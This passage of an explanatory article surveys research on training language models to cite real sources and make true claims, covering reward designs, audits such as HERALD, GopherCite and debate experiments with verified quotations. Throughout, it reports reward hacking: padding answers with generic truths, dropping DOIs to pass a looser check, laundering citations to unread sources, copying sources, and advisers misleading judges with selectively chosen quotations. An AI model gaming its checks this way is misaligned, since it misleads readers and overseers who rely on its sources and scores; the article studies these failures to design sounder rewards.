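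The fifth check counts the references in answers that earned a positive reward. These answers averaged only 2.5 references before training, which suggests that they succeeded by citing little, and 7.5 afterwards. Goyal considers this especially strong evidence, but only 1.9% of the 160 answers earned a positive reward before training and 2.5% after, so the comparison is between three answers and four. The sixth check uses more data. The share of answers in which every reference was fabricated fell from 39% to 28%, or from about 62 answers to 45, so the model had improved its worst answers.

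None of the six checks covers relevance, and Goyal found a problem with it. One question was about how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The original model cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia.

We should expect some drift of this kind when a model has no search tool and is rewarded only for citing references that exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mentions a 2025 study by Niimi, who found that models reproduce references more accurately the more often other works cite them. The surest way to name a real paper from memory is therefore to name a famous one. In Goyal's test answers, mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. Citing famous papers helps when they are also the right ones. On a cancer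 question, for example, the trained model learned to cite the landmark trials of immunotherapy.

The trained model's reward also fell the most on the cannabidiol question, so citing famous papers did not help there and looks like a habit that spread from other questions. Goyal did not rate the relevance of the 287 verified references, so how far the habit spread is unknown. The six checks make it unlikely that repetition or formatting inflated the score. But if many of the 119 additional references are off topic, the training raised the score without giving readers better sources, which would be reward hacking.

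Developers can reward relevance directly when they already know which paper is right. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with a search tool to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. The model is rewarded only for finding that paper, so it gains nothing by returning a famous but unrelated one. However, it also gets no reward for a different paper that supports the passage equally well, and for most questions people ask, no one has identified the correct paper in advance.

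### The missing DOIs

The share of the model's references that included a DOI fell from 54% before training to 14% at step 750. Goyal takes this as a sign of more careful citing. Models can rarely reconstruct a DOI's string of characters, and *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* reports that DOIs are the least accurate part of the real references that models give. A model that leaves out DOIs it does not know is slightly more honest, and its readers no longer follow wrong DOIs to unrelated papers.

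The model may instead have learned to avoid the stricter DOI check. A reference with a wrong DOI can fail even if its title and authors are correct, while a reference without a DOI goes to the looser title search. On a question about irritable bowel syndrome, six of the original model's eight references failed, four of them because the DOI belonged to another paper. The title search might have accepted some of those four.

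This could matter a lot for the main result. The share of references with a DOI fell by 40 percentage points, and the share of fabricated references fell by 8.8 points. If 22% of the references that lost their DOI were real works that would have failed the check only because of the DOI, that would account for the whole improvement. Goyal could test this by removing the DOIs from the original model's references and checking them again, but does not report doing so.

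Both readings may be partly right, since leaving out DOIs satisfies both a careful author and a lenient checker. A developer who wanted to keep the DOIs could give a bonus for a correct one, so that leaving it out would mean a lower reward.

### Rewards for true short answers

Other researchers have rewarded models for true claims instead of real references. The simplest case is a factual question with a known answer, where a model that leaves out the answer has to say "I don't know," and the developer can choose how to score that. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. On its main test, a model of the same size and family as Goyal's, which could also read retrieved documents, went from 43.5% wrong answers to 19.4%, and from 48.8% correct answers to 56.6%. It declined to answer the remaining 24%.

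By comparison, a reward that gave −1 for anything except a correct answer produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also 39.5% wrong ones, and the model almost never said "I don't know". GRPO learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. If one attempt is wrong, another is "I don't know" and none is right, both get −1, so training doesn't favor the honest answer. If "I don't know" gets 0 instead, training favors it over the wrong answer.

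As in the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose, the points determine how confident a model must be for guessing to score better than abstaining. If abstaining earns *a*, answering is better when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *a*, where *p* is the probability of being right. For *a* = 0, the threshold is 50%. Wei and colleagues also tried *a* = −0.5 and *a* = 0.5, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. With the higher threshold, the model declined 33.7% of the questions instead of 15.4% and got 15.8% wrong instead of 26.9%, both changes in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

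### Graded scores for long answers

If a long answer is scored by the share of its claims that are true, a model can raise its score by leaving things out without saying so, or by adding true claims. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and eight are true, for a score of 0.8. Deleting the two false claims raises the score to 1, which is what the developer wants, but so does deleting everything except one safe claim. Keeping the errors and adding ten obvious truths raises it to 18/20, or 0.9.

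Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen in early experiments. When they asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", their model replied that he was an immigration lawyer, said that details about his work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. Their paper, which also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a reward with three parts:

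*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* × log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

Here *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that a web search supports. The first part measures precision, the second measures detail, and the third measures relevance and general quality. A language model extracts the claims, checks them against the search results and acts as the judge. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

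They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Parts of the reward | Supported claims, share of all | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
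| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (*μ* = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1, *μ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest preference score. It had padded its answers with true but general statements, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Anyone who looked only at the checked claims would have picked it as the best model. The relevance part prevented most of the damage but slightly lowered precision. The researchers chose the version trained on precision and relevance as their main model, so their headline results don't involve the detail part.

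Despite the worry about omission, the model trained on precision alone gave more supported claims than the original. Its answers contained fewer claims (about 40 compared with 46) because the unsupported ones fell by more than half. The supported ones may have increased because the first part of the reward slightly favors answers with more true claims. A single true claim scores 1/2, and nine true claims score 9/10. Language models produced every number in the table, with no human evaluation.

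Others have not managed to repeat the gains so far. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested this method and four others on the same model and found no substantial improvement from any of them. When they tried to follow this method's original setup, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. This is weak evidence against the original result because they used a tenth of the published amount of training.

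Their analysis of the reward is more useful. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of their model's biographies, and the average reward rose with the number of such claims because the relevance part carried too little weight to offset them. This short run shows that the reward allows padding, but not that it caused the padding, because the other methods that produced long answers included such claims at least as often.

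A model that works from supplied documents can also raise its score by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models rewarded for staying faithful to their sources learn to do this, and that the usual defenses only shift the problem.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use an all-or-nothing reward called Binary RAR (for "retrieval-augmented reward"). A language model compares the whole answer with passages from web pages collected in advance. The reward is 1 if the language model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

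This removes the benefit of padding. Ten obvious truths cannot rescue an answer that contains an error, and they add nothing to an answer without one. The abstract of the conference version, presented at ICML in 2026, explains that graded scores can be exploited "by producing fewer or more generic claims." The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with each kind of reward:

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Score on a test of general helpfulness |
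|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Graded | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

For long answers, the two rewards reduced false claims by similar amounts. They differed mainly in helpfulness, which fell by almost a quarter with the graded reward and hardly at all with the other. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, because the graded reward here seems to have been the claim score alone, without the relevance part that protected quality in that work.

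The model retained its knowledge after training with Binary RAR. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of short questions about often obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess anyway, it was right as often as before training.

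Because the reward depends on contradictions, an invented claim passes if none of the collected pages mentions the subject, a weakness similar to that of an existence check. Vague claims also pass more easily than precise ones because they contain less to contradict.

### What an all-or-nothing reward costs

Binary RAR gives the same reward for "I don't know" as for a correct answer, so a model can never gain by answering, however confident it is. A second term in the training, the KL penalty, keeps it answering. This penalty grows as the model's behavior moves away from that of the original. With a weak penalty, one model in the researchers' experiments learned to give overly short answers that avoided errors but were less helpful. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. The result with the weak penalty contradicts the claim, in the conference version's summary for general readers,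 that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers."

Even with a suitable penalty, the method can favor brevity. The researchers show mathematically that it makes answers with errors rarer and leaves the proportions among error-free answers unchanged. But short answers are more likely to be error-free. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are detailed and 10% are brief, and that 10% of the detailed answers and 80% of the brief ones are error-free. Error-free answers then make up 17% of the total (9% detailed and 8% brief). If training removes all answers with errors and keeps these proportions, the share of brief answers rises from 10% to 47%.

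Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded long-form answers only if a source supported every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. They left out the KL penalty, and their models wrote much less. When Qwen3-4B answered questions about a supplied document, the share of its answers that were fully supported rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. On biographies written from memory, the share rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but the trained model refused about 30% of those requests and the scoring counted each refusal as fully correct, so refusals could account for most of that gain.

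To restore the detail, they tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this did not increase the number of claims. They also tried rewarding the number of claims directly, which increased it but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

A developer cannot learn which claims the reader needs by counting them. In a follow-up, *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same group had two language models write a checklist of key points for each question, then rewarded answers for covering them. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. The last column shows how often a judge preferred its creative writing to that of a fixed comparison model, although none of the rewards targeted creative writing.

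| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer | Creative writing preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Support, key points and a judge's preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The all-or-nothing reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the model covered fewer of the points readers needed and won half as many writing comparisons. The losses were larger on a second model, where coverage fell from 36.4% to 16.3% and claims per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs that model shortened its answers so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

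The combined reward gives half a point for full support, up to 0.4 for key points, and 0.1 if the judge prefers the answer. An answer with one unsupported sentence can therefore still earn something for its content. Both models improved on all four measures under this reward, except that the second model made slightly fewer claims. Their support improved much less than under the strict reward. Wang and colleagues also needed much more work to score answers than a mechanical check requires, because every question needed its own checklist and a language model had to judge whether each sentence was supported and whether the answer covered each key point.

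## Rewarding models for citing only what they retrieved

When a model has a search tool, a developer can compare its references with a log of what the tool returned. An existence check, like the one in Goyal's reward, does not use that log. Suppose a model reads two news articles about a bridge collapse and then cites the official inquiry report, which it never opened. The citation passes because the report exists. The report may even support the claim, but a reader would wrongly assume that the answer came from it. Citing a real source that the model never retrieved or used is called citation laundering. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) uses the term differently, to mean treating many pages that repeat one weak source as independent confirmation.

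A program can catch part of the problem by checking that every cited document appears in the log of search results. This check needs no answer key or judge, so it seems like a good addition to a reward. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it works, first on logged answers and then by training models.

### Auditing a reward before training

Developers often find loopholes in a reward only after training a model on it. HERALD is a method for finding them before training. A program takes a logged answer, makes it worse in one specific way, and scores both versions with the reward. If the worse version scores at least as high as the original, the reward has failed, because it gives a model no reason to avoid the worse behavior.

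Most of the logs come from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which answered questions that require combining facts from several passages. It searched a fixed collection in which every passage has an identifier, so a program could apply three exact checks:

| Check | What it flags | Edit that tests it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | An answer given without any search | Delete all searches and keep the answer and citations | 1.6 |
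| Not retrieved | A citation to a real passage that no search returned | Replace a citation with a real passage that no search returned | 1.2 |
| Does not exist | A citation to a passage that is not in the collection | Replace a citation with an invented identifier | 1.0 |

Liu and colleagues added these penalties to a base reward that gives points for a correct answer, well-supported citations and the right format, and subtracts points for searches, invalid actions and length. The base reward also has seven warning flags, including one for citing something the model never retrieved. But each flag subtracts only about 0.08 points, while a correct answer can earn 1.15.

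To launder a citation, the editing program ranked up to eight unretrieved passages by the words they shared with the question and the answer. The researchers tested both the top-ranked passage and whichever passage earned the highest reward. The second is a worst case, because finding it requires computing the reward, which uses the benchmark's answer key.

### The check that closed the gap

The simplest rewards failed badly. A reward for correct answers alone scored every laundered or invented citation the same as the original. When the reward also included a penalty for each search, deleting the searches raised the score.

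The base reward did much better. It rejected every deleted search and every invented source on the 593 questions that suited all three edits. Its weakness was laundering:

| Reward | Failures with the top-ranked passage | Failures with the highest-scoring passage | Average change in score, highest-scoring passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.3% | 6.7% | −0.49 |
| Base and the retrieval penalty | 0% | 0% | −1.69 |
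| Base and all three penalties | 0% | 0% | −1.69 |
| Base and a larger bundle | 1.7% | 3.4% | −2.13 |

The researchers tried all eight combinations of the three penalties. The failure rate was zero in the four that included the retrieval penalty and stayed at 6.7% in the four without it. The other two penalties added nothing because the base reward already caught what they were meant to catch.

The repaired reward had no failures in 593 questions, but it could still fail occasionally. If its true failure rate were 0.5%, a sample of this size would contain no failures about 5% of the time, so Liu and colleagues report 0.5% as the upper bound. The base reward can fail more often than 6.7%. Its worst-case rate rose to 13.7% when they ranked passages by another method and tried 16 for each answer, and it ranged from 10.6% to 19.6% on logs from four different models. The retrieval penalty prevented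 all of these failures too.

When the penalty was halved from 1.2 to 0.6, the worst-case rate was still 3.2%. Laundered citations gained up to 0.81 points under the base reward, which the full penalty outweighed but the halved one did not. A developer can set the penalty above the largest gain found in any collection of logged answers, but a model in training may find edits that gain more.

A laundered citation probably scored well when the replacement happened to be a passage that the benchmark lists as supporting the answer, because the reward gives credit for naming the right passage whether or not the model read it. In those cases the reader may even get a better source. But the editing program guessed at the passage by matching words, and a model that learned to do this would also be guessing. Outside a benchmark, there is no answer key to check those guesses against.

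### How an extra penalty can backfire

The larger bundle of penalties lowered the average score of laundered answers more than the retrieval penalty did, but it let more of them through. One of its other penalties takes off 0.8 points for citing a passage outside the benchmark's list of supporting passages. If an answer already has this penalty, changing the citation can remove the penalty.

One logged answer shows the arithmetic. The original cited a passage that the model had retrieved but that was not on the list. The edit replaced it with an unretrieved passage that did not trigger the 0.8-point penalty:

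| Effect of the edit on the score | Base | Base and the retrieval penalty | Larger bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain under the base reward | +0.81 | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| New penalty for an unretrieved citation | – | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Old penalty that no longer applies | – | – | +0.80 |
| Total | +0.81 | −0.39 | +0.41 |

An edit that had raised the reward lowered it under the retrieval penalty alone, but raised it again under the bundle. This reversal accounts for nearly all of the bundle's failures. The worst-case failure rate was 13.9% among answers that already carried the 0.8-point penalty and 0.2% among the rest.

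Adding a penalty is therefore safe only if a model can't remove it by behaving badly. Developers can easily overlook this because they usually think of a penalty as something an answer either incurs or avoids, and the problem doesn't show up in the average score. The bundle also penalized about a quarter of the answers that had followed all the rules on searching and citing, mostly because the benchmark's list of supporting passages is incomplete.

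### What training changed

Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with GRPO, one on the base reward and one on the base reward plus the retrieval penalty. Everything else was the same, including the order of the questions. Each copy produced 58,368 attempts in groups of eight. The researchers tested both copies on 256 new questions from each of three benchmarks.

The copy trained with the penalty cited somewhat better. Its citation precision, the share of its citations that were correct, was 2.0 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6), and the share of supporting passages it found was 1.5 points higher. Its answers were correct 1.4 points more often, but that difference could be due to chance. On the hardest benchmark, MuSiQue, the results don't rule out a loss of up to 3.5 points.

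The penalty did not reduce unretrieved citations, the behavior it targets, because the rate was already close to zero without it. In 3,840 test answers, the copy trained without the penalty never cited a real passage it had not retrieved, while the copy trained with the penalty did so seven times. That is weak evidence of an increase, since the seven answers could come from as few as two questions.

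The better citations are also hard to attribute to the penalty, because it applied to only 18 of the 58,368 training attempts. These fell into seven of about 7,300 groups, and the penalty changed the training signal in five of them. Two training runs usually produce different models even when their rewards are identical. The researchers trained only one model on each reward, and the confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. The two-point improvement could therefore be ordinary variation, and checking this would require repeating the comparison with several runs.

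### Why a sound check can teach so little

The main reason is that the model had almost nothing to unlearn, since it cited an unretrieved passage only about three times in 10,000 attempts during training. The audit showed that the base reward would not penalize laundering, but not that this model was inclined to do it. The penalty may still be worth having because it removes the gain from laundering if a later model learns to do it.

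GRPO can also cancel a penalty altogether when all eight attempts in a group incur it. Liu and colleagues say this is why two of the seven groups were unaffected, but those two groups would then account for 16 of the 18 flagged attempts, leaving only two for the other five groups. Something else must have canceled the penalty in at least one of the two.

Making the penalty larger would not solve the problem. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training models to carry out tasks safely, analyzes what happens when one attempt in a group breaks a rule. GRPO divides each score by the spread of the group's scores, and a huge penalty increases that spread. In a group of eight, the offending attempt can therefore never count as more than about 2.6 standard deviations below average, however large the penalty. A large penalty also shrinks the differences among the other seven attempts, so the model learns less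 from them.

Rewarding good searches gives a model feedback more often, including on questions where it never breaks a rule. *STAMP* (2026) identifies which cited documents support the answer, then credits the search or page visit that first found each one.

When a check is exact, though, enforcing it is simpler than training a model to pass it. The software around the model can refuse any citation that isn't in the log. The agent in *ATTRICITE* works this way, since its final choice must be a paper it has already retrieved. Rao and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would let research agents give only the addresses of pages they had visited. Such a rule takes effect immediately, and other parts of a reward can't outweigh it.

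### Retrieved but not read

A document can appear in the log even if the model saw only a line or two of it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined how often current models open the pages they cite. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, the models relied on short search engine extracts, which for Luna were typically under 600 characters. The unopened pages would all pass a retrieval check that counts search results as retrieved.

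Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the pages they had cited and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of main claims that seriously overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Supplying the full text without the instructions reduced the share much less.

A model may read a document and cite it without having based its answer on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then searches for a document to support that answer. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the document to reach its answer.

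Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for such citations by planting text. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions from five supplied passages. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

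The citation switched to the passage with the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test may overstate the problem, because the altered passage did contain words from the answer, so citing it was not entirely wrong. Still, the test shows that a citation to a retrieved passage is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

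Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to reward a model directly for using its sources in *Proof-of-Use*. Their model must say after each search whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it will rely on. It gains a point if every identifier it cites was among the results and loses a point otherwise. The training program then damages the cited evidence and measures whether the model becomes less likely to call it helpful. A model that ignores its sources would not react to the damage, so it would earn less.

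### Rewards that also score support

A retrieval check doesn't test whether a document supports the claim it is cited for. An answer can also pass by citing everything the search returned, which *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls "citation hacking." Some rewards therefore include a support check, which requires a language model as a judge.

*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) presents Ground-GRPO, a method that does this in a simple setting. The model receives the documents along with the question, so it does not search for them. A statement that contains a correct answer scores 0.5 points, plus another 0.5 if the cited documents support it or minus 0.5 if they do not. A statement with no correct answer scores 0 regardless of its citations, so a correct statement with a bad citation scores the same as a wrong one.

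Citations improved in most tests. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, the citation score rose from 74.7 to 88.0 out of 100. Sometimes the answers got worse as the citations improved. When the smaller Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning first, its score for answer correctness fell from 62.5 to 51.3.

CaRR ("citation-aware rubric rewards") covers both retrieval and support. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) designed it in *Chaining the Evidence* for puzzles that require many searches. One puzzle leads from a hospital charity through an unnamed Canadian city to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for the final answer got it right by working from the last few clues, without identifying the city.

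CaRR splits each puzzle into single facts, about ten on average, and scores an answer in three steps:

1. A judge checks that the answer names the people, places or things that each fact involves.
2. A program collects the text of the cited pages from the agent's own log, and the judge decides whether that text supports each fact.
3. A program checks that the supported facts form a chain leading to the final answer.

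The second step checks retrieval without a separate penalty. If the agent never retrieved a page, the log has no text for it, so citing it earns no credit. The program also reads at most 20 cited pages, which limits the benefit of citing everything. Because laundering earns no credit, this design avoids the problem of one penalty canceling another.

The score for supported facts makes up 30% of the reward, and only correct answers receive it. With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 36.6% on four difficult search benchmarks, compared with 28.7% for one rewarded only for correct answers. A 30-billion-parameter agent gained 6 points. On a set of puzzles, the larger agent also supported more of the facts, 6.6 out of about 10. The agent rewarded only for correct answers supported 5.3, down from 6.2 before that training.

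Without the third step, the smaller agent's average fell to 31.9%, because the agent learned to find things that fitted single facts but had no connection to the answer. When wrong answers could also earn credit for supported facts, the average fell to 27.1%, lower than with no support score, because the agent learned to collect those facts at the expense of getting the answer right.

A support score can also be too easy to satisfy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarding a 9-billion-parameter model for the share of its sentences that the sources supported raised that share from 87% to 99%. But its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, mostly copied, and its score for containing the correct answer fell from 45.5 to 27.6. CaRR is less exposed to this problem because it counts support only when the answer is correct. However, it needs questions with known answers, and the facts it checks come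 from the way the puzzles were built. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not carry over directly to training on open-ended questions.

The judge is another weak point. In a manual review of 164 facts from ten answers, it was right about support for 95.1% of them and wrong about roughly eight. A lookup in the search log makes almost no such mistakes, but it checks only whether the model retrieved the source it cites.

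## Checked quotations as help for a weaker judge

A quotation gives a judge more information than a reference does. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, and the judge can then weigh them without reading the rest. This is most useful when the judge can't read the source at all, for lack of time, access or expertise. Relying on a quotation also leaves the judge dependent on whoever picked it.

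### What counts as a match

The strictest checker searches the source for the exact characters of the quotation. This rejects many genuine quotations, because copying can turn straight quotation marks curly or leave a hyphen from the end of a line in the middle of a word. A practical checker converts both texts to the same plain form before searching. It also sets a minimum length for quotations, since two or three common words will match almost any long document. With these adjustments, the check works well and would catch the invented quotations that some lawyers have attributed to real cases.

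Ellipses are harder to handle. The program can split the quotation at the gap and look for the pieces in order, but this lets a writer change the meaning. Suppose a source reads "The treatment worked in mice. It has not worked in people." The quotation "The treatment worked … in people" passes, although it reverses the finding. A limit on the length of the gap would not help much, because the gap here is only six words. Square brackets cause a similar problem, because writers use them to add a clarifying word and the program has to ignore whatever is inside them.

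Scanned documents cause false alarms. Software that turns page images into text may read "modern" as "modem", and an exact search then rejects a correct quotation. The checker could allow small differences, but then it might accept "The drug is now recommended" when the source says "The drug is not recommended", because only one character differs. A person should therefore check near matches.

A translated quotation shares almost no wording with its source. If the answer also gives the original wording, a program can check that wording against the source, but only a person or a language model that knows both languages can judge the translation.

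### Accurate words, misleading choice

An exact quotation can still mislead. Suppose someone asks whether debates between AI systems help people judge answers, and a model says yes, quoting a research paper: "debate performs significantly better, with 84% judge accuracy compared to consultancy's 74%." The words appear in the abstract of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), but those figures come from debates between people. When the researchers used GPT-4 instead, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. A reader who saw only the quotation would draw the wrong conclusion about AI.

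The forum post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* includes several rules that make such selection easier to notice. Each quotation should be long enough, usually two to six sentences, for the reader to understand it without the model's explanation. Where possible, the AI system should quote one continuous passage rather than stitched fragments. It should mark every gap, name the author and link to the highlighted passage in the full document. It should also label its own inferences separately and tell the reader when it finds no reliable source. For important questions, a capable model should also search for evidence on both sides and quote it exactly.

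These rules reduce the work of checking but don't eliminate it. In the example, the GPT-4 result is in the paper's introduction, so a reader who opened only the abstract would miss it. Copyright is a practical obstacle. One commenter found that Claude's chat app had instructions to keep each quotation under 15 words, far less than the context the post recommends. The post gives no evidence that readers check more when an answer follows this format.

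### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had already trained a model to answer in roughly this way. GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind, passed each question to Google Search and used the results to write a short answer, followed by a document title and a quotation. While it wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the document, so every quotation matched its source. Without that restriction, the model quoted its source exactly about 75% of the time after its first stage of training.

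Exact matching could not show whether a quotation supported the answer, so the researchers had people compare pairs of answers and mark whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it. They trained a second model on about 33,000 comparisons to predict these ratings, and used its predictions as a reward and to pick the best of several answers. This second model saw the quotation but not the rest of the document, so it could not penalize GopherCite for leaving out a sentence that contradicted the answer.

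Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to 115 factual questions both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5% for answers and passages that people had selected. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, the model scored 67%. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted ratings, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and about 80% for explanations.

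Menick and colleagues warned that a supported answer need not be true. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The format encouraged this error, because a model that must quote something can't easily give the true answer if nobody has written that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

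Other true claims are also hard to support with a short quotation. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to quote something about every president's career. A claim about what share of Wikipedia's plant articles contain the word "foam" would require counting. A model can also quote one study without mentioning that others failed to repeat its result. To catch such omissions, Menick and colleagues suggested adding a second model that looks for quotations against the answer. This would also help with the claim about presidents, which would stand unless the second model found a counterexample.

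### One adviser or two

Michael and colleagues tested the value of an opponent in an experiment with people in every role. The judge had to choose between two answers to a hard question about a science fiction story that the judge could not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted exact quotations in yellow, so the judge knew that those words came from the story. Together the debaters could reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story per round.

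For comparison, other judges had only one adviser, called a consultant, who was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The consultant had twice as much space per round as each debater, so both methods allowed the same amount of text and quotation. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% of the time with one consultant, although the debates were about a third shorter.

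The researchers traced 52% of the errors with a consultant to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage if they find it. But in 46% of the errors in debates, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or quotation. The comparison is weaker because the researchers introduced the consultants partway through and six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team.

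*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with AI advisers. A program compared each quotation with the story and labeled it verified or unverified. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations. In the main test, 21 people judged 47 questions. Language models acted as judges in separate tests.

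| Experiment | Advisers | Judges | Correct with no adviser | With one adviser | With two advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This time AI debaters did help, perhaps because they were better than the GPT-4 debaters in the earlier study. Khan and colleagues generated 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

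The selection of quotations again explains many of the errors. In 74% of the judge's mistakes with a single consultant, the consultant was defending the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence from it. In 67% of the mistakes after debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. When the judges were language models, more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A developer who trains a single model to convince people with genuine quotations may therefore make it better at misleading them.

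These results come from a favorable setting. One of the two answers was always right, one debater always defended it, and a short text contained the evidence. Khan and colleagues cite two 2022 experiments by Parrish and others, which found that debates of one or two turns did not help people even on such reading questions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on a subject that judges already had opinions about. People with mainstream or skeptical views assessed claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultation, and debate led to higher accuracy in both groups. The benefit was clearest for people with mainstream views. Skeptical judges were 69.0% accurate after debates and 64.3% accurate after consultations, but this difference could be due to chance. The skeptical judges in the debates had also started 2.7 points ahead, so they improved by only two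 points more.

### What the marking added

None of these results shows how much the verification marks themselves contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to show some judges the same quotations without the marks. In the closest test, Khan and colleagues gave a GPT-4 Turbo judge only arguments, only quotations, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because advisers defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Quotations therefore help, but the test removed them along with their marks, so it can't separate their effects.

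Some indirect evidence suggests that the check matters. Of 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that, without any check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

The marks did not always work, because some language models acting as judges believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Software could prevent this by removing quotations that don't match the source text, much as GopherCite's software blocked them. The judge would then never see an invented quotation, but would still see only what the advisers chose to quote.

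### A verdict based on passed checks

In all these experiments the judge decides by overall impression. No rule fixes how many verified quotations are enough, so nobody can calculate how often a judge will accept a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues propose such a rule in the 2026 paper that contains the example of the conference schedule. The reviewer may ask the model anything, but only passed checks count toward acceptance. As with the schedule, the reviewer draws checks at random and rejects the claim at the first failure. Otherwise the reviewer keeps a running measure of the evidence:

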